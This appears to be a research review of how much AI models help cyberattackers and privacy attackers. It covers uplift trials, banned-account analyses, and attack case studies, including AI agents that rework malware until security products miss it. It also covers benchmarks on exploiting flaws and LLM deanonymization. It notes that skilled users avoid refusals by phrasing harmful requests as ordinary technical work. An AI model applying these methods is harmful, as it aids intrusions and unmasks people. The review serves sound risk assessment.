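This trial is rare in measuring both novices and experts with and without AI. It found a significant gain for novices and a non-significant one for experts, but that doesn't prove that the gains differ. To show that, the researchers would have to test the interaction between skill level and AI access. The size of the novices' gain is also unclear, because the paper gives their rate without AI as 0.04 points a minute when reporting the gain, but as 0.06 elsewhere. Their rate with AI was 0.07, so if the higher figure is right, they improved by only about a sixth.

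In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to nine models working without a person. On both programs, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts on a seven-point scale. A novice who gave such a task to one of these models could now submit an expert-level analysis without understanding it. The test programs were small, though. The models worked by reading large amounts of code at once, and some real programs are too big for that. The share of the study's 4,000 real programs that exceeded a million-token limit ranged from 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the type of software.

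*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, examined differences among novices. In the trial, 38 people made 101 attempts at eight simple attacks, using either the internet alone or code written by models from mid-2025. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among those who worked both ways, the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers.

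Some of that catching up might have happened anyway, because people selected for low scores were partly unlucky and tend to do better next time. The researchers had also divided each attack into steps and had experts check that they were feasible. A novice acting alone would have to work out those steps first, so the trial measures help with carrying out a plan more than with making one.

#### Knowing how to use AI

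Tang and colleagues asked players in the competition how much they knew about security and how much they had used AI for it. Players who reported a lot of both scored highest. Among those with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 64% achieved intermediate to high scores. Among those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Only three players had reasonable security knowledge but little AI experience, and two of them solved at most one challenge.

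The measures of AI experience and security skill overlap, so these results don't establish that skill with AI can replace skill in security. The researchers judged AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, and someone who has solved more than ten has probably learned some security by doing so. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so the scores can't show whom the model helped most.

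The chat records show how skill made the assistant more useful. Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to it, while less experienced players succeeded in 27%. Players with security knowledge supplied their own theories, error messages and observations. One noted that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Weaker players often pasted in the whole challenge, asked for a solution, and tried again when that failed. One player with no security background did better by repeatedly asking the assistant to explain things, and had the second-highest score among complete beginners.

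Skill with AI also helped players avoid refusals. The least experienced AI users made up just over half of the players, but their chat records contained 91% of the refusals and similar safeguard errors. One had asked outright for a target's social security number. A safeguard that blocks clumsy requests may therefore stop more novices than experts, which is useful to a developer worried mainly about novices. It would do less to stop someone who knows how to phrase the same request as ordinary technical work.

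### What 832 banned accounts show

Volunteers in a trial may not resemble criminals, so Anthropic's records of real misuse are a useful check. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

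The score combines the attacker's threat profile (including technical skill), how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these factors. Risk formulas usually multiply them, so a zero for any one makes the whole risk zero. Multiplying would hide from investigators, for example, a case in which an inexperienced user with no harmful intent accidentally produced a working attack program.

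Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), explaining about 8% of its variation. Removing skill from the score left the six highest-risk accounts in the same order. Guru and colleagues infer that an attacker's skill is a weak predictor of how much AI helps them.

The score doesn't measure uplift because it includes no estimate of what each attacker could have done without Claude. A professional who would have broken into a company anyway could get a similar score to a beginner who couldn't have started alone. The weak correlation is also positive, with more skilled attackers scoring slightly higher, so it doesn't support the idea that the least skilled gain most.

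An attacker's skill is hard to judge from account activity. About 80% of these attackers used Claude Code, and when an agent writes the programs and runs the commands, the record reflects the agent's competence as well as the user's. Errors in judging skill would weaken its measured correlation with other variables, even if skill mattered a lot.

The analysis is more reliable on what attackers used Claude for. About 69% used it to develop attack tools or other capabilities, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, as more low- and mid-skill attackers began using Claude during live intrusions. Better detection may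 explain part of that rise.

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a suspected state-sponsored group that ran a spying campaign using Claude Code. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, but this group stood out because it had built software around the model that let the agent chain the stages of an attack together with little human involvement. Building such software takes skill, but that advantage may not last, because anyone can now download similar software.

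### Three attackers with different resources

#### A state-linked group

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a spying operation that the company links to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It had its own malware, a fake-login platform and clear intelligence priorities, such as military drones. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

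AI made this group harder to keep out of its targets' systems. Normally, an attacker has to spend time and money replacing malware once security products can recognise it. This group's AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting its malware and modified the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the automated process. The group would probably have spied on these targets without AI, so the uplift was in speed and persistence.

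#### A lone activist

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14. The attacker used stolen keys, so other customers were billed for the AI. The attacker stole data including party donor and membership records, and built a search engine for looking up people connected with the targeted movement.

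Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn a low-level activist into an advanced threat. The scale is striking for one person, but the case doesn't establish how skilled the attacker was beforehand. Someone working alone with few resources could still be a good programmer with plenty of relevant experience. The attacker exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and used Claude to develop and debug the attack. The attacker may have been unable to do this without Claude, or Claude may only have sped up the work.

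#### A low-skilled criminal

Investigators had much better evidence of the attacker's skill in a campaign against FortiGate devices, which many organisations use to protect their networks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who broke into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The campaign relied on weak passwords and on controls that the owners had left open to the internet.

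AWS rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. In one case, the attacker gave a model a victim's full network layout and working passwords. In several organisations, the attacker took over the system that controls staff accounts. AWS thinks an operation on this scale would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

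According to the same records, the attacker usually failed and moved on when a target had fixed its known flaws or closed off the expected route. The models produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't repair a failed attack or adapt when conditions differed from the plan. AI thus seems to have made up for a lack of skill against poorly defended devices, while attackers needed skill to benefit from it against well-defended ones. This fits Schneier's concession that these models work better for skilled attackers.

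This limit may already be shifting. The FortiGate attacker mostly used AI for plans and tools. A newer agent might have diagnosed the failures by itself, as Claude Code apparently did on RAND's challenges a few months later. But those challenges had known solutions, whereas some FortiGate victims may have had no exploitable flaw.

#### Familiar methods at a lower cost

Anthropic argues that attackers now differ more in their goals than in their sophistication, because criminals and activists have access to the same AI as governments. The evidence in its report supports a narrower claim, that AI reduced the labour involved in familiar techniques such as using stolen passwords, sending deceptive messages and exploiting unpatched equipment. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The activist's WordPress flaw was new, but exploiting website flaws is an old method.

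Attackers working without help gain the most from the labour AI provides. It saves some time for a government agency that already employs 50 hackers, but it gives a lone criminal something like a small staff. AI can also make it worthwhile to attack small organisations, which may once have earned attackers too little to justify the effort. However, Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so attackers' own judgement still mattered in those cases.

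### Which attackers do investigators see?

We can't tell from records of misuse whether unskilled attackers gain more from AI, because an attacker's skill affects whether anyone discovers them. AWS learned so much about the FortiGate campaign because the attacker left plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker with the same AI might have left nothing to find. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, who are often less skilled.

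Other biases work in the opposite direction. A novice who asks a model for help but never breaks into a system has no victims, so nobody reports the failure. If 1,000 novices tried and one succeeded, the published record might include only the success. In the RAND trial, by contrast, the researchers could count everyone who failed.

As with the biology cases, Anthropic picked its cyber cases for being notable, which favours surprising stories like the lone activist's. It chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail to match to known techniques, which probably leaves out people who gave up after a few messages. Neither source covers attackers who run open models on their own computers, where no company can watch them. Skilled attackers have more reason to do that, and find it easier.

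Investigators could reduce some of these problems by starting from victims instead of AI accounts, taking a random sample of break-ins, whether or not AI was used, and assessing each attacker's skill and methods. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which could support such work. The sample would still leave out failed attempts that nobody noticed, so it could show how the mix of successful attackers was changing but not how much AI had improved any one attacker's chances.

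## How much does information about the target matter in cyberattacks?

Laboratory tests can show how the same attacker would do with less information, which records of real attacks can't. Researchers run one AI agent against the same flawed program several times and change only what they tell it, so any difference in success larger than chance must come from the information. In most of these tests, a few facts about the target about doubled the agent's success rate or raised it even more. A better model can find some of those facts for itself, but it may never be able to work out others, such as a password.

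### A ladder of information

A software flaw that isn't publicly known is a zero-day, and an attacker has to find it before using it. The flaw becomes a one-day once a public description exists but some owners haven't installed the fix. Attackers may also have information beyond that description.

| What the attacker has | What it adds | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target's address | A place to start looking | Anyone |
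| A public description of the flaw | Roughly what is wrong, and often where | Anyone, once the flaw is public |
| The patch, or the developer's fix | Which lines of code changed | Anyone, for open-source software |
| The source code | How the rest of the program works | Anyone, for open-source software; otherwise mostly insiders |
| A crash report | Where the program fails when someone triggers the flaw | Mostly developers and testers |
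| Valid credentials | A way past the login | Account holders, and anyone who steals or buys a login |

Attackers don't always gain information in this order. They can read open-source code before anyone has found a flaw in it, and they can use a stolen password without knowing of any flaw. Tests also differ in what they count as the lowest level of information. Some give the agent only a web address, while others include the full source code. Scores "without information" from different tests are therefore not comparable.

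### With and without a public description

In the best-known comparison, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent against 15 known flaws in real software (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). Given the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts, compared with one (7%) without the description. GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised the answers, because with the description it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended.

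Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but their results suggest that finding the flaw was only part of the problem. Without a description of the flaw, GPT-4 identified the right one in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the description had helped only by pointing to the flaw, GPT-4 should have exploited about four. The descriptions may have contained other details needed for the attack, or the agent may have used up most of its effort on the search. It took about as many actions without the description as with it, although it had more to do. Fang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because GPT-4 could process only a limited amount of text at once.

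A larger test the following year, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gap. It ran three GPT-4o agents against 40 critical flaws in web applications. The agents exploited up to 25% of the flaws when given a public description of them and up to 13% when not. Each figure is the best result from the three agents, so the 12-point difference isn't necessarily what any one agent gained.

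One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues counted any of eight kinds of damage as a success, whichever flaw the agent used, and AutoGPT sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll program, for example, it broke in through the login form instead of the page identified in the public notice. An accurate description can therefore reduce an attacker's success by drawing attention to a flaw that is harder to exploit.

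### Which information helps most?

Other tests compare more than two levels of information. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. To succeed, an agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. An agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws when it had only the source code, and on about 9.4% when it also had a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. Adding a crash report and the patch raised its success rate considerably further.

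CyberGym's scoring makes these descriptions look more valuable than they would be to many attackers. It gives credit only for the flaw that the researchers chose, so an agent that searches the code and finds a different one scores nothing, even though either flaw would usually be good enough for a criminal.

Researchers also disagree about which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats the code and description together as the most realistic combination, because the crash report and patch "leak parts of the solution". That is reasonable for a developer checking a new bug report, who has neither. But an attacker exploiting a one-day may well have the patch. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers have long studied patches to learn how to break into machines that haven't installed them.

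#### Patches and code

In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, to demonstrate 100 known flaws in web applications. They gave the models additional information one piece at a time.

| Information and help supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
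|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Plus the patch | 13% | 20% |
| Plus the full files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |
| Plus other relevant functions from the code | 38% | 54% |
| Plus worked examples, reasoning prompts and feedback | 68% | 72% |

With only the description, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did equally well. With the patch and the changed files, DeepSeek-R1 was 13 points ahead. This +13-point interaction makes model capability and information complements over this range, because the better model could do more with the extra code. In the last row, which adds feedback from failed attempts and help with using the information, the gap shrinks to 4 points. Careful prompting seems to have made up for much of GPT-4o's disadvantage.

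Zhao and colleagues traced 86% of the failures to missing context, such as how a program's files fit together. Most of that context was public because the programs were open source, but the models had only what the researchers put in the prompt. A modern agent can open the files itself, so missing context that reflects a lack of side information in a chatbot can reflect a lack of capability in an agent.

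#### Location

Knowing where a flaw is seems to be especially valuable. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a new agent, also running on GPT-4o, on the same 40 CVE-Bench flaws. The agent exploited 10% of them with no inside information, the same as two older agents, and 30% when it had the source code, the type of weakness and its location in the code. A simpler agent with the same information exploited 17.5%, so better agent design, like a better model, made the information more useful.

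The 30% may be too high for a real attacker, because Sajadi and colleagues worked out the locations by hand from patches, security notices and published attacks, and an automated scanner would be less precise. Even with good information, the agent sometimes failed. In 15 of the 25 failures they analysed, the agent misunderstood the flaw, and in four of those 15 the label for the type of weakness had misled it.

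A later study, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested six agents on 110 flaws in 15 web applications with three levels of information. Agents received only the application's address at the first level, also learned which pages were vulnerable at the second, and also learned the type of flaw on each page at the third. Knowing the vulnerable pages raised success rates by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Knowing the type of flaw as well added less and didn't help every agent.

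The same researchers also built eight simulated company networks, in which the agents had to spread from machine to machine. A map of the network gave little help to several agents, because they still had to work out which machines were weak. Details of the particular weaknesses helped more.

The strongest of the six agents was OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Its results show that repeated attempts can partly make up for a lack of information about the target.

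| GPT-5.5 with Codex | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average run, no hints | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Three runs combined, no hints | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Average run, fullest hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

Combining the successes from three runs without hints gave most of the improvement that a single run got from the fullest hints. An attacker can therefore make up for some missing information by paying for more computing. Three runs with hints would presumably have done better still, so the hints would still have helped. Repeated attempts are also riskier against a real company, because each one gives defenders another chance to notice. In the simulated networks, the agents repeatedly set off decoy machines meant to reveal intruders.

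### Giving an agent a library

Some hacking agents come with a knowledge base, a library of notes on known flaws and attack techniques. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the library from six such agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, and compared their scores on 22 challenges. Each agent tried each challenge twice.

One challenge involved a publicly known flaw from 2021. An agent called CTFSOLVER, whose library included working attack code for that flaw, succeeded both times with the library and failed both times without it. Identifying the flaw was usually not enough. Of 30 runs by 15 agents, 25 identified it but only eight exploited it. CTFSOLVER's library entry contained much more than a public description of the flaw, because someone had already done the hard part of the attack and written it down.

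Across all the challenges combined, however, four of the six agents scored higher without their libraries. Cruiser's score changed the most, rising from 42 to 57 points out of a possible 130. Its library contained sample passwords, and Cruiser kept trying similar ones when the real password was different. Without the samples, it searched more widely and got in.

The other changes ranged from 1 to 7 points, and a single attempt at a challenge was worth 2 to 5 points, so chance could easily explain them. The agents also seldom used their libraries, and Cruiser consulted its library in fewer than 21% of runs. The experiment gives good reason to think that a working attack for the right flaw helps a lot and that irrelevant examples can make agents perform worse, but it provides little evidence about whether libraries help on average.

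### Does a better model need less information?

The value of a flaw's description is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. A model that can't exploit a flaw even with a description gains nothing from it. Fang and colleagues tested nine models besides GPT-4, and all nine had a success rate of zero even with descriptions. A model that could find and exploit every flaw unaided would also gain nothing. As models improve, then, the value of a description should first rise and later fall.

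The comparison by Zhao and colleagues falls on the rising part of this curve. Adding the patch and the changed files raised GPT-4o's score by 13 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 26. Whether newer models have passed the peak depends on whether they are improving faster at exploiting known flaws or at finding new ones.

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 both at finding unknown flaws and at reproducing known ones from descriptions. When Wang and colleagues had agents search 431 open-source projects for unknown flaws, given only the code, GPT-4.1 found seven and GPT-5 found 22. With descriptions of known flaws, GPT-5 reproduced 22% of a sample of 300, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the full set. The number of flaws found roughly tripled and the reproduction rate slightly more than doubled, but the tasks were different, so this doesn't establish that finding flaws improved faster. The results do show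 that a better model can work out some of the information a description would have provided.

The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, suggests the opposite. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public results in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, Mythos Preview made knowing about a flaw more valuable, because the model could do more with that knowledge. A public description of a flaw would then be more useful to attackers in the days or weeks before everyone installs the fix.

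AI may improve the search for flaws even though the gain is unclear. Older methods were already finding a great many, which leaves less room for an obvious practical improvement. Google's automated testing service alone had found more than 13,000 flaws in open-source projects by 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. Still, finding flaws remained a bottleneck for AI agents in mid-2026. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find, trigger and then repair flaws in 920 real cases. The agents were usually good at the repair but had difficulty finding and triggering the flaw.

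Liu, Dai and colleagues didn't test Mythos Preview or its successors in AgentCyberRange, so their results don't show how much hints would have helped those models. A direct test would run several generations of Mythos on the same flaws, with and without descriptions, and give credit for exploiting any flaw. The gap between the two success rates should eventually narrow, because the rate with descriptions can't exceed 100%. Once models exploit nearly every flaw they know about, they can improve further only by getting better at finding flaws.

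A model's training also gives it some of this information in advance. Peng and colleagues found that stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, exploited the 2021 flaw more reliably in another of their agents than DeepSeek-V3.2 had. That agent still had its library, so what the models learned in training may not fully explain the difference. Peng and colleagues also note that a model's training can't cover a flaw that became public after the training ended. For recent flaws, an attacker's agent still has to look up the description or find the flaw on its own.

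### What can't a model work out?

A capable agent can find much of the information about a target itself. It can search the web for a description, download open-source code, and work out from the code where a flaw is likely to be. But it can't work out a long random password by reasoning, so if an attack depends on one, a better model doesn't close the gap between attackers who have the password and attackers who don't.

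*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how much information about the target matters. It tested three agents, each with three models, on 12 known flaws in web applications, and varied how much help the agents had with logging in.

| Help with logging in | Average of nine combinations | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| A valid login token, supplied in advance | 50% | 67% |
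| An instruction to log in | 28% | 50% |
| None | 3% | 8% |

The best combination used Claude Sonnet 4. In the same agent, GPT-4.1 scored 50% with a token and zero with no help. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore led by 17 percentage points with the token and 8 without it, which would make access and model capability complements. But with only 12 flaws in the test, those leads represent two flaws and one flaw, so the difference between them means little. The larger result, that nearly every attack failed without help, is much less likely to be due to chance.

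Even so, the test can't isolate the effect of lacking a password. Agents that received no help also weren't told to log in, and some may have failed because they didn't realise they needed to. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling every agent that the flaw was behind a login and giving only half of them a working account.

Attackers can also find credentials during an attack. In one of the AgentCyberRange networks, GPT-5.5 found an administrator's login details in a database on a machine it had already broken into, and used them to reach the next part of the network. In another, agents took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the login details that would have let them continue. The agents started both attacks without these credentials, so getting them depended on how well they searched. A better model should find more of the credentials stored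 in places like these.

Attackers can also get in by guessing weak passwords, as the FortiGate attacks showed. CVE-Bench uses random passwords and forbids agents to guess them by brute force, which makes it a better test of finding software flaws but leaves out one of the easiest ways into a real system. If a password is strong and isn't stored anywhere the attacker can reach, the attacker still has to steal it, buy it or recruit an insider, unless the model can find a flaw that bypasses the login.

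## In attacks on privacy, does the data or the model do the work?

To unmask an anonymous writer, an attacker compares the anonymous record with outside data about named people and looks for two records that belong to the same person. If the anonymous record contains nothing distinctive, or the outside data doesn't cover its author, no model can make the match, whereas an attacker who lacks a password may still find a flaw that bypasses the login. Recent experiments show that, when a match is possible, language models identify far more people than older software did, and that people who have revealed more are far easier to identify.

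Researchers usually score these attacks on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. If 100 people are findable and the attacker makes 20 guesses, 18 of them right, precision is 90% and recall is 18%. An attacker can usually raise precision by guessing only when confident, but will then find fewer people.

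### The same data with better methods

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) divided the attack into four stages to see what a language model added.

- **Extract:** a model summarises each person's posts as a profile of jobs, places, interests and similar details.
- **Search:** software converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and shortlists the most similar candidates.
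- **Reason:** a model compares the shortlisted candidates and picks the likeliest, or none.
- **Calibrate:** the attacker scores how confident each match is and discards the weaker ones.

In the main test, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had publicly linked their accounts, so the correct matches were known. The researchers first removed names, links and other direct identifiers.

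| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The people and their posts are the same in every row, so the improvement comes from the method. At 99% precision, adding reasoning improved on embedding search by about 41 percentage points. Letting the model work on the problem for longer (high effort) helped only when the attacker could tolerate almost no mistakes.

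The classical method's 0.1% is a poor baseline for an attacker without AI, though. The method was adapted from the 2008 Netflix attack and reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. A patient human reader would notice much more. The method also used AI itself, since a language model filled in the checklist from the Hacker News posts.

The 45.1% is also less certain than it looks. It corresponds to about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones, so a few more mistakes would force the attacker to discard many good matches. Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% in a separate analysis of what looks like the same setting.

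### More films or more reasoning?

To see how much the data mattered, the same researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both the site's largest film community and smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the two places as if they came from different people, and the attack had to match the two sets. These are the results at 90% precision with high reasoning effort.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall |
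|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% |

Overall recall was 5.2% with low reasoning effort, and the extra effort multiplied it by about 1.6. By comparison, recall was about 15 times as high among people who shared ten or more films as among people who shared one. Nearly half the users shared only one film, which helps explain why overall recall stayed low regardless of effort.

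This comparison of data and model is uneven, because going from one film to ten is a big change, while effort is only one setting on one model, GPT-5.2. Replacing the language model with classical matching is a bigger change to the method, and it cut overall recall at 99% precision from 2.8% to zero. Lermen and colleagues don't report how classical matching did for people who shared many films, so we can't calculate how much the model's effect depends on the amount of data.

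These users also chose which films to mention. People who mention the same ten films in two places probably write more in general, and the extra text may have identified them. The Netflix experiment avoided this problem by varying the number of ratings directly, but the Reddit attack was harder because a model had to infer most ratings from people's comments and there were almost ten times as many candidates.

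### How much does it help to narrow the search?

Knowing someone's city or profession lets an attacker rule out most candidates before comparing any profiles. Lermen and colleagues simulated this by shrinking the pool of Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, recall changed as follows.

| Candidates | Embedding search | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% | +8.0 |
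| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% | +20.7 |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% | +22.9 |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% | +28.6 |

Reasoning helped most when the attacker had the least information to narrow the search, so over the range tested it substitutes for that information. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 100 million candidates and estimated that an attack with reasoning would still find 27% of targets. That pool is more than 1,000 times larger than any they tested, so the estimate is very rough.

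These tests also gave the attacker something valuable, the knowledge that every target had an account in the pool. A real attacker may be looking for someone who never joined the site. Let π be the share of targets who are in the pool. The attack correctly finds a share T of them and matches a share W to the wrong account. It also matches a share F of the absent targets to somebody. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

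Suppose a model correctly identifies 50% of the targets who are in the candidate pool and matches another 1% of them to the wrong person. It also matches 1% of the targets who aren't in the pool to someone who is. If every target is in the pool, 98% of the model's matches are correct. If only one target in 100 is, the same model's matches are correct only 33% of the time. A stalker who knows that an ex-partner posts on a particular forum therefore has a large advantage over someone checking a list of strangers who may not post there.

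Lermen and colleagues conclude from another Reddit test that their attack could still achieve 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, that would require F to be below about one in a million, but they measured F on 5,000 people, far too few to establish such a low rate. If F were really one in 10,000, their test could easily have missed it, and precision would be about 8% instead of 90%.

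### Telling the model whom to look for

Ko and colleagues tested another kind of side information, the target's identity. Their InferLink benchmark has 60 pairs of invented tables, such as a company's customer records and a set of anonymous reviews. Each table has ten records, and exactly one person appears in both. They asked an agent either to find anyone who appeared in both tables or to find a particular customer in the anonymous one. Specifying the customer reduces the possible pairings from 100 to 10.

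| Model | No target named | Target named |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 29 of 60 (0.48) | 43 of 60 (0.72) |
| GPT-5 | 51 of 60 (0.85) | 51 of 60 (0.85) |
| Claude 4.5 | 55 of 60 (0.92) | 59 of 60 (0.98) |

Naming the target helped o4-mini, the weakest model, the most, by 23 percentage points, compared with 7 for Claude 4.5. But Claude 4.5 had only five failures to begin with, so it couldn't have gained more than 8 points. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that a good model can partly make up for not knowing whom to look for. Naming the target removed four of Claude 4.5's five failures and 14 of o4-mini's 31, so the stronger model benefited more as a share of its failures, although a change of four cases out of 60 could easily be chance.

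Naming the target didn't change GPT-5's overall score because it helped with one kind of clue and led to refusals with another. When the clues included personal habits, successes rose from 33 to 38 out of 40. When the clues were only times and places, successes fell from 18 to 13 out of 20. GPT-5 refused five of those 20 requests on safety grounds, but refused none when the target wasn't named. Ko and colleagues suspect that combining a name with locations made the requests look too much like tracking.

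The wording of the request mattered even more. When the researchers asked an ordinary business question about the same tables, without asking for anyone's identity, GPT-5 linked the right records in eight of the 60 cases and Claude 4.5 in 46. GPT-5's eight successes are a poor measure of its ability, since it linked the right records in 51 cases when asked directly.

### When the model already knows the person

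Models can also supply their own information about the target. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person. The interviews left out names but kept many career details. Wen and Li then asked models to name the person behind each interview, using 15 combinations of models and settings, some with web search.

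The best five combinations, all with search, named 47% to 48% of the subjects. Without search, the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15% to 28%. Those names could only have come from their training data.

Facts a model has memorised about people are side information built into the model, because the attacker could have found most of them on the web. A model's score without search therefore depends on both what it has memorised and how well it reasons. The same model would do worse against someone whose public pages appeared after its training ended, even if the clues were just as good.

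An informal test shows how much the data can matter when a model identifies people by their writing style. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from text she had never published, including some from high school. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), snippets of 150 words were enough. But the model couldn't identify people who had no published writing under their real names. It seems to have needed examples of a person's writing from its training to compare with the new text.

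#### Remembering a name or finding it

Wen and Li checked when each name first appeared, to separate names the model remembered from names it found. In about 22% of all interviews, Kimi K3 answered correctly and had searched for the name before any result contained it. In another 19%, it searched for the name only after a result had contained it. When Wen and Li repeated the test without search, Kimi K3 still got 81% of the first group right, but only 25% of the second.

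The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort setting scored about as well overall as Kimi K3 but depended much more on search. Taking search away from an attacker would therefore limit Kimi K3 less than its score with search suggests.

When the subject appeared in a search result, the models named the right person 91% of the time. The rate was above 88% for every search-enabled combination except Llama-4 Maverick. Even the best combination retrieved the subject in only 53% of interviews, so Wen and Li call retrieval the bottleneck. But retrieval also depends on the model's reasoning. A model that interprets the clues correctly writes better searches, and one that has already guessed the name can search for it directly.

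#### The same models with different clues

The models' success also depended on the person's job. Averaged over all the combinations, they confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications often identify one person, whereas many actors share the same film credits.

Wen and Li also took 143 interviews that at least one model had solved and replaced identifying details with plausible false ones. This changed less than 1% of the characters but cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%. Among models with search, success rates on the unaltered interviews ranged from 42% to 97%, so a few details could matter about as much as the choice of model.

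Masking only the names of people, places and organisations was less effective, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85% of the interviews. The identifying information was often an ordinary phrase, such as a description of a role and how long someone had held it.

### Can models do more than a skilled investigator?

Lermen and colleagues argue that models make these attacks cheaper without necessarily exceeding human ability, because a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had compared GPT-4 with people at inferring facts such as someone's location or income from their posts, and found that GPT-4 was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster.

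The speed figure compares one person reading every profile with one person running many copies of GPT-4 at once. For a single profile, GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds and a person took a few minutes. The experiment also couldn't show whether GPT-4 was better than a person, because its answers were scored against labels that people had assigned.

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, simulated phone-location records around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. The researchers searched the web themselves and judged 25 of the volunteers identifiable. An AI agent identified 18 of those 25. Attempts took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. Among the 16 people the researchers had judged unidentifiable, the agent named only one, incorrectly.

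The agent found nobody the researchers thought impossible to find, which supports the claim that it was no better than a skilled person. But the researchers already knew everyone's name, so their searches were much easier than the agent's. They also didn't measure how many people an investigator without the names would have found, or how long the search would have taken.

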